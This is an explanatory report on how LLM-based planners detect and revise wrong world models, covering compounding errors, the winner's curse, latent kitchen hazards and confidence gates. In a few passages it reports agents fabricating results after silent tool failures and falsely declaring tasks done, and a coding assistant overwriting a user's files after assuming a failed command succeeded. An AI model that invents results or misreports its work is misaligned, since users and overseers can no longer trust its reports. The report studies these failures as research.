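# When a language-model planner's world model is wrong: detecting the error from failures and deciding when to revise

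## What a world model is in a language-model planner, and what it means to trust it

A language-model planner is a software agent in which a large language model chooses actions toward a goal. To choose well, the agent needs to predict what each action will do, such as whether a command will start a server or a key will open a chest. Whatever it uses to make those predictions is its world model. If the world model is wrong, the agent may plan carefully and still fail. A world model can be wrong from the start because the language model learned from text about a different environment, or it can become wrong later when somebody updates the software the agent works on.

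The idea of a world model is older than language models. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, connects it to control engineering and to reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), where researchers have long used models of how a system changes to compare actions before taking one. The term now also covers video generators, learned simulators and much else. The useful sense for a planner is the narrow one, in which a world model takes a situation and an action and predicts what comes next.

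### The loop around the language model

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token, or fragment of text. Training adjusts the function's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. The model by itself only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to read that text and carry out the actions in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

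In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the task, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of previous events. The model returns text that contains an action, such as a terminal command. The harness carries out the action, adds the action and its output to the record, and calls the model again. This continues until the task is done or a limit is reached. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs only about 100 lines of code for a loop, one prompt template, one tool (the command line), a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps.

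An observation is the output an action returns, and the context is the text the model receives on a given turn. Zhu writes the history at step t as h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ), a sequence of alternating observations and actions. The agent needs this history because it rarely sees the whole state of its environment. For example, a terminal shows the output of the last command but not the rest of the disk.

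The model's parameters usually stay frozen while the agent works. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) give three reasons in *Learning on the Job*: retraining needs costly infrastructure, it can erase what the model knew, and every update requires new evaluation and safety testing. So an agent that works out a difficult customer request today has to work it out again if the same request arrives tomorrow, unless the harness has stored something outside the model. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that people can inspect such a store, edit it and transfer it to another agent.

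Such a store can also be enough to improve an agent's performance. Tablan and colleagues ran Mistral Large, a model with downloadable weights, on simulated bank customer service. After each episode the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote a short rule into an external memory. Its success rate on single attempts rose to 1.6 times that of the same model with document search alone. When the agent also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline. The model's parameters never changed, though the benchmark's grader was free of noise, which few workplaces can offer.

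### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

The planner is the part of the agent that picks actions. Its rule for choosing them is called a policy, written π(a | h, g), which gives the probability of choosing action a given the history h and the goal g. A world model, written W(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The world model does not depend on the goal, just as heating a flask has the same effect whatever the chemist hopes to achieve.

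*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a policy and a world model with an agent that has to synthesise a compound X. The agent can heat, purify and analyse samples competently, but its world model predicts that X is stable up to 120 °C. X actually decomposes at 100 °C, so the agent ruins the sample by heating it. A note to use a lower temperature next time would repair the policy for this task only. If the agent instead noted that X decomposes at 100 °C, that would repair the world model and also help an agent that has to store X, ship it or choose an instrument to analyse it.

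Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, call the world model descriptive and the planner normative. They argue that confusing the two makes it impossible to tell whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or from a wrong objective or search. The two are easy to confuse in a language model because one set of parameters can do both jobs. Zhu explains this by treating an agent's experience as a single string of text in which observations and actions alternate. After an observation, the most natural continuation is an action, so the model acts as a policy, and after an action, the continuation is an observation, so the same model acts as a world model.

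Stored notes can also make it hard to separate predictions from advice. Tablan and colleagues store notes of the form "when this situation arises, then do that", which advise the agent what to choose. Wang and colleagues store claims of the form C ∧ A ⇒ Y, meaning that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, outcome Y follows. Only the second type predicts something that the next observation could contradict. From here on, "rule" means a claim of the second type.

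### Five forms of world model

An agent can represent the same knowledge in different forms. One example is the rule in a text game that a locked chest opens only for a player who has the key.

| Form | The fact about the chest in that form | Can a person inspect it? | How does a person correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit knowledge in the parameters | Nothing visible; the agent tends to fetch the key before trying the chest | Only indirectly, through behaviour or by analysing the network | By retraining |
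| Language model prompted as a simulator | Asked what "open chest" does without the key, the model answers that the chest stays shut | The prediction, yes; the knowledge behind it, no | By adding text to the prompt, with no guarantee of effect |
| Written rule | "If the player holds the key, 'open chest' opens the chest" | Yes | By rewriting the sentence |
| Dependency graph | An arrow from "hold key" to "open chest" | Yes | By adding or deleting an arrow |
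| Program | `if "key" in inventory: chest = "open"` | Yes, and a computer can run it against past observations | By changing the code |

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent comes within a set margin of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse range of simple goals, it must have learned, at least implicitly, an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that recovers an approximation of this model from the agent's choices, and the approximation improves as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

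The theorem is of limited use when an agent has just failed, because it assumes that the agent already does well across many goals in that environment. This may not be true if the environment is unfamiliar or has recently changed. Zhu also cautions that ordinary language-model training on text prediction does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long sequences of actions.

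Prompting the language model as a simulator makes its predictions explicit. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of such systems by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes WebDreamer, a web agent that uses GPT-4o to predict the page that would follow each candidate click and then scores the predicted pages. A click typically changes only a few elements among thousands of tokens, so some systems predict only the change. The predictions are still limited by what the frozen model knows. Li and colleagues cite results in which language models identify the correct next state more than 75% of the time but rarely exceed 65% when the test is agreement with a full procedure.

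Written rules, graphs and programs store knowledge outside the model's parameters. A typical rule, from a system called WorldMind, is that the agent "must hold a knife before slicing". Language models write and read such rules easily, but the rules may be incomplete or contradict one another. A graph has a fixed format for objects, preconditions and effects, which makes gaps easier to spot. A program gives reproducible predictions, provided that someone can specify the environment in code. Chu and colleagues argue that real revision of a world model requires a symbolic form like these, because only then are the governing rules separate objects that one can change. This is a position rather than an experimental result, but it is hard to dispute that one can delete a false sentence from a file and that no comparable operation exists for a few parameters among billions.

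Most working agents have a mixture. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, observe that the pieces are usually scattered across parameters, prompts, databases, tools and controller code, which makes the whole hard to inspect and update. Correcting one piece leaves the others unchanged. If a developer fixes a written rule, the old assumption may survive in the frozen parameters, and the corrected rule may never reach the planner unless the harness puts it into the context. Li and colleagues report that in Steve-Evolving, a Minecraft agent, the bottleneck was getting stored knowledge to the planner, more than storing it.

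### The present situation and the way things work

Any prediction relies on both state beliefs, which are claims about the present situation, and rules, which are claims about how the environment responds. For example, "The flask on the bench contains X" is a state belief, and "X is stable up to 120 °C" is a rule. Wang and colleagues store the two separately. Their system deletes the state beliefs at the end of every episode but carries the rules over to the next, so a false rule can spoil later tasks that have little to do with the one in which the agent learned it.

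When a plan fails, the agent can replan, which means choosing new actions under the same rules, or revise, which means changing a rule. Planners replan routinely. In the standard scheme that Zhu describes, the agent plans several steps ahead, executes only the first, looks at the result and plans again. Chu and colleagues reserve revision for systematic prediction failures that replanning within the existing model cannot resolve.

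Replanning and revising the rule can each be the wrong remedy. If the rule about 120 °C is wrong and the chemistry agent replans after losing its sample without changing the rule, it may switch to a different vessel, heat the next batch to 110 °C and lose that one too. If the rule was correct and the flask held a different compound, rewriting the rule introduces an error that affects every later task involving X. The ruined sample alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. Even if the flask did hold X, as Wang and colleagues note, the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel.

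### Trust as acting without a check

In this report, a planner trusts a prediction when it acts on the prediction without checking it. Trust is separate from how confident the planner sounds, because a planner may call a prediction nearly certain and still check it, or express doubt and act without checking.

A reported accident from July 2025 illustrates this kind of trust. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was using Google's command-line coding assistant when its command to create a directory failed. The assistant allegedly proceeded as though the directory existed and moved files into it one after another, overwriting all but one of them. Another account in the database gives Gupta's diagnosis that the assistant never made a "read-after-write" check to see whether the directory was there. The rule behind its prediction was sound,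 since the command for creating directories normally creates them, but the assistant derived a false state belief from that rule and then acted on it.

One extra command would have exposed the error. But an agent that followed every action with a separate check would double the number of its actions, so it has to trust some predictions without checking them. Systems differ in how they decide what to trust. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, screen individual predictions, which they call foresight when the planner sees them before acting. Their system computes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a prediction and withholds the prediction from the planner if the result falls below a threshold. This measures only the model's own confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong, whereas looking in the directory checks the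 prediction against the environment. Wang and colleagues screen rules instead, and don't let a new rule guide a plan until independent observations have supported it.

### A command that worked 20 times

In a fictional example, an agent maintains the software of an online shop. Its notes contain the rule that, once a new version has passed its tests, command D deploys it, meaning puts it live. D has worked 20 times. The network is unreliable, and temporary faults make correct commands fail 15% of the time. Today the agent runs D and gets an error, and the old version is still live. Every further command takes time and costs money, so the agent can run only a few more.

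The error could be due to temporary noise. The agent could also be wrong about the current state, for example by believing it is logged in when its login has expired. Or an overnight update may have changed what D does, making a previously true rule false. The agent has four possible responses.

- It can retry, running D again with the rule and the plan unchanged.
- It can replan, keeping the rule but reaching the goal by another route, such as the hosting company's web page.
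- It can probe, spending an action to learn something, for example by opening D's help page or by sending a harmless command over the same network.
- It can revise, rewriting the note so that D no longer deploys the service, or does so only under some further condition.

Researchers have built test environments for this problem. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) give agents a set of tools with meaningless names, then make valid calls time out at random and reassign some of the names between tasks. An agent should retry after a timeout, since discarding a correct hypothesis means having to rediscover it, but it should revise its hypothesis when a name has been reassigned. *Bench2Robust* (2026) likewise separates routes that stay blocked for a whole episode from runs of temporary failures. It allows at most two random failures in a row on the same tool, so a third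 cannot be chance. The shop's network has no such limit, and the agent has seen D fail only once, so it cannot rule out chance.

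## How errors in the world model damage a plan

The agent in the shop has to predict the result of a single command, but most plans are longer, and one wrong prediction can spoil every step that depends on it. Errors can add up from step to step, lead the planner to choose a plan that only looks good, or stay hidden until the damage can't be undone.

### Errors that add up

If a world model predicts each step of a plan correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, then a plan of h steps goes entirely as predicted with probability p^h. For a 20-step plan, that probability is about 0.36 at 95% accuracy per step and about 0.82 at 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for plan length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The longest plan that still succeeds with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 13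 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving language models a table of words with a number for each word, then asking for a running total as words arrived one by one. Nearly all the models got the first total right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, the models made more mistakes on later turns, so one error made the next more likely and p^h was too high. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. For an agent that checks the environment and corrects its mistakes along the way, p^h can be too low.

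Predictions about an environment also get worse when each one builds on the last. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets. GPT-6-Sol predicted the next board five times in a row, and a score of 100 meant that every unit was in the right place. When the model knew every player's orders, it scored 96 on the fifth step if it received the true board each time, but 83 if it continued from its own predictions. When it knew only one player's orders, the scores were 87 and 54.

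The number of steps matters less than p^h implies. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could tell if a sequence of actions would complete a task in 31 text games. All the sequences were correct. The models made more mistakes when they had to simulate a larger share of the steps, but some long tasks were easy and some short ones hard. Most of the difficulty came from a few key steps, especially ones that required scientific knowledge. An agent with errors like these may need to correct only one rule to rescue a long plan.

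### Losing track of the present state

An agent can have the right rules and still fail because its beliefs about the current state no longer match the true state. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) studied this in three simulated tasks: moving objects between containers, finding a way through locked rooms, and chaining tool calls. After every action, the agent updated a written record of the state, which the researchers compared with the simulator's exact state. They made the tasks harder by adding things to track and making each action depend on more conditions.

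In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell abruptly, from 100% with 5 rooms, containers and items to track to zero with 20 or more. The written record usually went wrong before the actions did. In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the boundary between success and failure, agreement between the record and the true state dropped below half before the first invalid action, typically two steps before. In nearly all the other failed runs, the two happened on the same step. We would expect this order if wrong beliefs about the state caused invalid actions, but it doesn't prove that they did.

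Song and Cai argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a smooth decline, so the abrupt one points to a limit on how much state the agent can maintain. But compounding errors can also produce a steep drop. Over 40 steps, the maximum in their main experiment, lowering the accuracy of each step from 99% to 95% would cut the chance of a flawless run from 67% to 13%. They also state in their abstract that stronger models reach the boundary later, but their measurements don't support this. GPT-4o-mini could track about 19 things, and the larger GPT-4o about 16. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can fail even when its rules are intact.

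### How large the loss can be

The simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement learning, limits how far a world model's errors can distort the predicted value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for a task of H steps, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1. With their symbols slightly simplified, it reads:

|V − V̂| ≤ δH + εH(H − 1)/2

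V is the total reward the policy earns on average in the real environment, and V̂ is the total the world model predicts. δ is the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step. ε is the largest share of probability the model assigns to the wrong next states, so ε = 0.05 means it misplaces at most 5% of the probability at any step. The second term grows with the square of H because an error at one step can affect the reward at every later step, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the possible damage.

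This version overstates the damage in long tasks, because it lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at each step even after there is little left to misplace. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and the predicted distribution of states. Each step preserves at least 1 − ε of the previous overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε)^t remains. This is p^h again, with 1 − ε as the accuracy per step. If the rewards are predicted perfectly (δ = 0), the sharper bound is

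|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε

For 20 steps and ε = 0.05, the older formula bounds the error at 9.5 out of a possible 20, and the sharper one bounds it at 7.2. With ε = 0.01, both bounds are a little under 2. No formula based on these quantities alone can give a tighter bound than the sharper one, because Lobel and Parr construct environments in which the error equals that bound.

The lemma is less informative when the world model contains a false rule. Because ε is the largest error in any state, it equals 1 if the model assigns probability 1 to an outcome that never happens, as it would if an update had stopped command D from deploying anything. The bound then permits an error of 19 out of 20. The actual damage depends on whether the plan uses that rule. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that a learned world model's total prediction error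 is only weakly related to how well an agent plans with it, while errors about the variables that matter for the decision are strongly related. Yang and colleagues make a similar point with two actions whose true values are 80 and 100. A model can rank the actions correctly even when its value estimates are far off, and can choose the worse one even when they are nearly right.

The lemma also implies that the policy that looks best in the model falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the prediction error. The error can count twice because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

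### Choosing the plan that the model overrates

A planner with an inaccurate world model tends to overrate the plan it chooses. Suppose the shop's agent has four ways to deploy the new version, and its world model predicts how likely each is to work.

| Plan | Real chance of success | Predicted chance | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run command D | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Use the hosting company's web page | 60% | 65% | +5 |
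| Copy the files by hand | 50% | 75% | +25 |
| Build a new server | 60% | 40% | −20 |

The model's errors average zero, so it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. But the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted chance of success, which is to copy the files by hand. That plan is the worst of the four and much less likely to work than predicted.

Comparing more plans makes the overestimate larger. Suppose every plan really has a 60% chance of success, and each prediction is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. With one plan, the average prediction is 60%. With two, at least one prediction is too high three times out of four, so the chosen plan has an average predicted chance of 65%. With ten, that average is almost 70%, while the real chance is still 60%.

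A planner that chooses the option its model rates highest tends to choose one that the model overrates. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces earlier reports of it in auctions and in managers' decisions. It can occur even when the model is accurate on its data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an accurate, well-calibrated model predicts that its recommended option will do about as well as the best one possible, but the option achieves nothing. The search for the best option leads to a region where data are sparse and the model is least accurate. A planner may likewise favour an unusual plan because the plan relies on an untested rule.

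Ni and colleagues observed this effect in the game Diplomacy. At each turn their agent drew up several sets of orders, a fine-tuned language model (Qwen3-1.7B) predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set with the best predicted result. When the model's input included only the agent's own orders, the predicted gains rose with the number of candidates but the real gains did not. When the input also included the other players' orders, the predictions were good enough for more candidates to help, and with ten candidates the agent did almost as well as one that used the game's actual rules.

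Searching for longer can have the same effect as comparing more plans. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested world models that predict compressed images, without a language model. In one task, navigating around a wall, the planner sampled 300 action sequences in each round and concentrated its search around the best 30. After 11 rounds, its plans succeeded 56% of the time. After 30 rounds, the plans scored even better under the model, but only 39% succeeded. The effect was small or absent in six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested.

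A planner can fail because it missed a good plan that the model would have rated highly, so a failure does not always mean that the model was wrong. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) studies image-based models and counts a failure as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model and computing budget. Replacing the planner raised success in all nine combinations of model and benchmark on the paper's standard tests.

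Planning with a bad model can be worse than not planning. In a small test in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a simple policy without a world model scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. A planner that looked three steps ahead using a verified program scored 7.5, as did one that used the true environment. A planner that looked two steps ahead using a language model's predictions scored 0.0. Formatting may explain some of that failure, because any reply that couldn't be parsed counted as a prediction that nothing would change.

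### Short rollouts, an older remedy

Researchers in reinforcement learning met these problems before anyone used language models as planners. One of their remedies was to keep rollouts short. A rollout is a series of steps predicted by the world model, each starting from the state predicted by the last. At 95% accuracy per step, a five-step rollout is entirely right 77% of the time, compared with 36% for 20 steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains a world model on real experience, simulates a few steps at a time from real states in that experience, and trains the policy on many of these short rollouts.

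Janner and colleagues first derived a bound to find the best rollout length, but taken literally, the best length under it was zero, which meant not using the model at all. The bound assumed that the model's errors would grow quickly as the policy changed and reached new states. The growth they measured was slower, particularly with more training data, which justified short rollouts. They also trained several world models and picked one at random for each step, so that the policy could not exploit the errors of any single model. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later adapted the length of each rollout to how reliable the model seemed in that region. The method is still in use, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes training with roughly 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones.

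Part of this carries over to language models. An agent that plans several steps, takes one and then plans again also starts each rollout from a real observation, and the Diplomacy scores show how much the true board helps. But MBPO keeps retraining its world model on new experience, while a language model's parameters usually stay frozen, so the same error can return in every rollout. MBPO also samples complete states from its records, while a language-model agent often sees only part of the state and has to fill in the rest, so even the first step may start from a false belief. Finally, short rollouts are meant to limit errors that grow with distance, so they don't help when a one-step prediction is already wrong, as it would be if command D no longer deployed anything.

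### Failures that appear later

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can also miss harm that appears later. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a simulated kitchen for studying such cases. Written rules define 262 objects and 77 actions, including what each action requires and changes. Six language models each planned 100 cooking tasks, and a program executed the plans step by step.

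An immediate failure breaks a requirement and stops the action, as when the agent tries to chop lettuce that is still in the fridge. A latent failure breaks no requirement, as when the agent slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the same unwashed board for salad vegetables. Every action works, but the salad is contaminated. The program therefore tracks hidden properties such as contamination and inspects the final state after the last step. Lu and colleagues call a latent failure irreversible if no later action can repair it. Contaminating the salad is irreversible, but forgetting to salt the soup is not, because the cook can still add salt.

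Each model produced a failure-free plan in at most 17% of tasks. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans contained a latent failure, and 20% to 45% contained an irreversible one. GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest, but nearly all of those plans also contained an irreversible failure.

Lu and colleagues then tested a prompt they call counterfactual foresight, which told the model to predict what each action would change, check for hazards, and revise the action if necessary. Latent failures per plan fell from 1.11 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.06 to 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 1.09 to 0.92 for the older Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested the parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state on its own cut immediate failures by 61% but left latent failures unchanged, while checking for hazards on its own halved latent failures.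 So to reduce latent failures, the model had to look specifically for harm that the next state might lead to.

Feedback from the environment did not solve the problem either. With ReAct, a method in which the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, GPT-5.4 had almost no immediate failures, but its latent failures rose to 1.98 per plan. The agent received no error message when the board became contaminated, so it had nothing to react to, and the extra actions it took while replanning created more opportunities for harm.

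### When an accurate simulator does not help

An agent with a perfect simulator should do better if wrong predictions were the only problem. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that can read images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The agents crossed a frozen lake, navigated rooms, controlled a robot arm and pushed boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before each action, they could try it in an exact copy of the environment. In two comparison conditions, the agents either did not know about the simulator or had to use it before acting.

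Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator at least once in 7% of cases, GPT-5 in 21%, GPT-5-mini in 61%, and Llama-4-Maverick in almost all. When the simulator was available, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The average fell from 35% to 27% for Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator most. There were some clear gains, such as GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. When the researchers made simulation compulsory, average performance fell in every task.

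The predictions in these tasks were correct, so the harm came from how the agents used them. Simulation sometimes helped an agent understand the situation or plan ahead. More often, agents repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the result. Agents that simulated more succeeded less often, perhaps partly because they simulated more on hard tasks. The models also answered questions about images, with a video generator available as the simulator. It made almost no difference to their accuracy, and GPT-5 never used it.

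Accuracy still matters, since Zhang and colleagues found that perfect foresight helped their agents and noisy foresight hurt them. Foresight also helped in SIMMER, where the prompt specified what to check and when to revise the action. Qian and colleagues' agents had to work this out for themselves, and they often used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them. This is safe with an exact copy of the environment, but with an imperfect world model, each added alternative is another chance to choose a plan that the model overrates.

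## Detecting that a prediction was wrong

An agent with a false rule can't correct it until something shows that a prediction was wrong. An error message is the most obvious sign, but many wrong predictions don't produce one, and error messages also appear when the rule is right. The agent can instead write down what it expects an action to do, take the action, and compare the result with the prediction.

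### Why error messages are not enough

Some failures produce no error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) calls a failure "signalled" if the tool reports that the call failed, for example with a timeout, and "unsignalled" if the tool reports success but returns something unusable, such as empty or truncated data.

Agents are much worse at noticing a failure when no error message signals it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools of agents built on six models. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. The 59% overstates their ability to detect these faults, because they also reported non-existent problems 27% of the time. Prompting the agents to check the result of every call did not eliminate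 the difference in detection between the two kinds of fault.

A wrong value that the agent accepts can spread to later steps. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, agents reused the value from a silent failure in 42% of cases (56% for GPT-5.4), but never reused an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The agent went wrong when it first received the bad data and accepted it, before any retry, so a check several steps later would come too late.

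Error messages can also mislead an agent whose rule is correct, as when the online shop's network is briefly down. And when an error reveals a real problem, it may reveal only part of it. Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EGO2WORLD*, built a simulated kitchen from annotated cooking videos. If an action there breaks several requirements, the agent is told only about the first one. Their agent therefore replans both after errors and when it has gone a set number of steps without seeing an object it needs, in which case it goes to look at the object.

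Checking the result catches many silent failures. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that build shapes in computer-aided design software. Without a check, the agents declared the job done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 attempts produced a valid shape that was not the one requested. When the agents had to measure the shape before declaring the job done, the number of valid but wrong shapes fell to 5 of 156.

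### Recording the prediction before the action

To detect that a prediction was wrong, an agent has to compare it with the outcome, so it must record the prediction before it acts. A language model asked afterwards what it had expected already has the result in its context and can easily produce an expectation that fits. *WMLLM* (2026) describes an agent that searches for good solutions to optimisation problems and must predict each candidate's score before submitting it. The paper calls this prediction an "active commitment made before feedback is available".

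Language models sometimes make such predictions unprompted while they reason. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that explicit predictions of the next state in a model's reasoning were right 70% of the time before the model was trained to predict environments and 78% afterwards. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that changing a mail server's routing would not help, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing. The analysis could include only turns in which the model stated a prediction, so a harness that has to detect errors reliably needs to request one every time.

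EvoBelief, Wang and colleagues' system, which stores rules separately from state beliefs, is an example of what the record can contain. The harness gives the model one draft action to evaluate but not change. The model returns the expected outcome and observable change, whether the action is feasible, any critical unknowns, and the stored rules it used. It makes this prediction both with and without the stored rules. If only the prediction with the rules is wrong, the rules are the likely cause.

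After the action, the model reports whether the prediction matched, but ordinary code determines whether that report counts as evidence about a rule. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* supports limiting the model to this comparison. In that study, agreement between two language models was 0.91 when they compared agents' answers with the truth but only 0.58 when they classified how the agents had behaved, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

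### WorldEvolver, step by step

WorldEvolver, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, makes a prediction before every action and checks it afterwards. They tested it in two text games: ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores, and ScienceWorld, where it carries out school science experiments. The same frozen language model serves as planner and world model. Each step runs as follows:

1. The planner drafts an action, such as opening a fridge.
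2. The system retrieves the five past actions whose wording is most similar to the draft, with what the agent observed before and after each. It gives these to the world model, along with any rules learned so far.
3. The world model predicts the next observation.
4. A confidence gate decides whether the planner sees the prediction.
5. The planner chooses its final action.
6. If this differs from the draft, the world model makes a new prediction for the new action.
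7. The agent acts, and the system stores the result and compares it with the prediction.

Without the sixth step, the system would sometimes compare the outcome of one action with the prediction for another, and a change of plan would look like an error in the world model. With Gemma-4-26B as the model, the planner changed its draft in 5% to 17% of the steps in which it saw a prediction, depending on the game and the type of agent.

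To compare the prediction with the actual observation, a language model breaks both texts into short facts about objects and their relations. "The fridge 1 is open. In the fridge 1, you see an apple 1" becomes (fridge 1, is, open) and (apple 1, in, fridge 1). A prediction that states the same facts in different words therefore doesn't count as a mismatch. If the facts differ, the language model looks for a general rule that would have prevented the mistake, such as "Examining an object does not move it." Each rule has a score that rises or falls with later evidence.

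The comparison can find a mismatch even when the agent's rules are correct. If the fridge also contains an egg, the two sets of facts differ because the world model had no information about the egg, even though it was right about what opening a fridge does. The system can also miss part of what could be learned from a mismatch, because its instructions only call for rules about what an action leaves unchanged. If an action has an effect that the world model did not predict, the system registers a mismatch but has no instruction to write a rule about that effect.

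### How the confidence gate works

The gate in the fourth step withholds a prediction if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is below a threshold. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that mean is:

q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root keeps long predictions from scoring low just because they contain more tokens, but it also makes the score less sensitive to uncertainty about a single important word. Suppose a prediction has 20 tokens, and the model is certain of every token except the one that specifies whether a chest opens or stays shut. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, q is still 0.5^(1/20), or about 0.97.

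The threshold therefore has to be very close to 1. Zhang and colleagues found that values near 0.99999 worked well. At that threshold, the model must give the whole text of a 20-token prediction a probability of at least 0.9998. The gate only controls which predictions the planner sees. If the planner keeps its draft action, the system still compares the withheld prediction with the outcome, so the prediction can reveal an error without influencing the plan.

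The case for a gate rests on Zhang and colleagues' finding that noisy foresight hurts an agent. They measured how often a Gemma-4-26B agent chose the same action as a teacher. The agent matched the teacher most often with perfect foresight, less often with none, and least often with noisy foresight.

### Better predictions, small gains in planning

WorldEvolver greatly improved the world model's predictions. The table shows how often Zhang and colleagues' world models predicted the next observation word for word.

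| Model | ALFWorld, model alone | ALFWorld, WorldEvolver | ScienceWorld, model alone | ScienceWorld, WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6% | 37.0% | 0.6% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 3.6% | 52.9% | 0.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.7% | 56.4% | 7.6% | 62.0% |

Some of this gain probably came from learning the wording of the games' replies, since a correct prediction worded differently scored zero. On a measure of word overlap, Gemma-4-26B's improvement in ALFWorld was smaller, from 35 to 77 out of 100. Most of the improvement came from the stored examples. The same model predicted 47% of ALFWorld observations exactly with examples but no rules, and only 8% with rules but no examples.

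The effect on planning was much smaller. Gemma-4-26B completed more tasks with WorldEvolver than without a world model in all four combinations of game and agent type. Its largest gain was in ScienceWorld, from 44% to 52% of tasks solved within five attempts. GPT-5.4-mini improved in two combinations and got worse in the other two. In every case, the uncertainty ranges with WorldEvolver and without a world model overlapped, so these results don't establish that WorldEvolver helps agents finish tasks. The gate looks useful, since success was higher with it in all eight comparisons.

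Another test helps explain the gap between prediction and planning. Clearing the memory before each recorded sequence of actions lowered Gemma-4-26B's rate of exact predictions in ScienceWorld from 52% to 21%, but clearing it before each planning task lowered success by only about one percentage point. A wrong prediction harms a task only if it leads to a bad action that the agent can't correct after seeing the real outcome.

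### Errors that the model is confident about

A confidence gate can only stop wrong predictions that have low confidence. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. WorldEvolver's predictions were poorly calibrated. In ALFWorld, their average confidence was 0.99, while their average word overlap with the real observation was 0.76. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 0.98 and 0.61. Word overlap is not the same as the chance of being right, but the gaps are wide enough to show that the confidence scores can't be read as probabilities.

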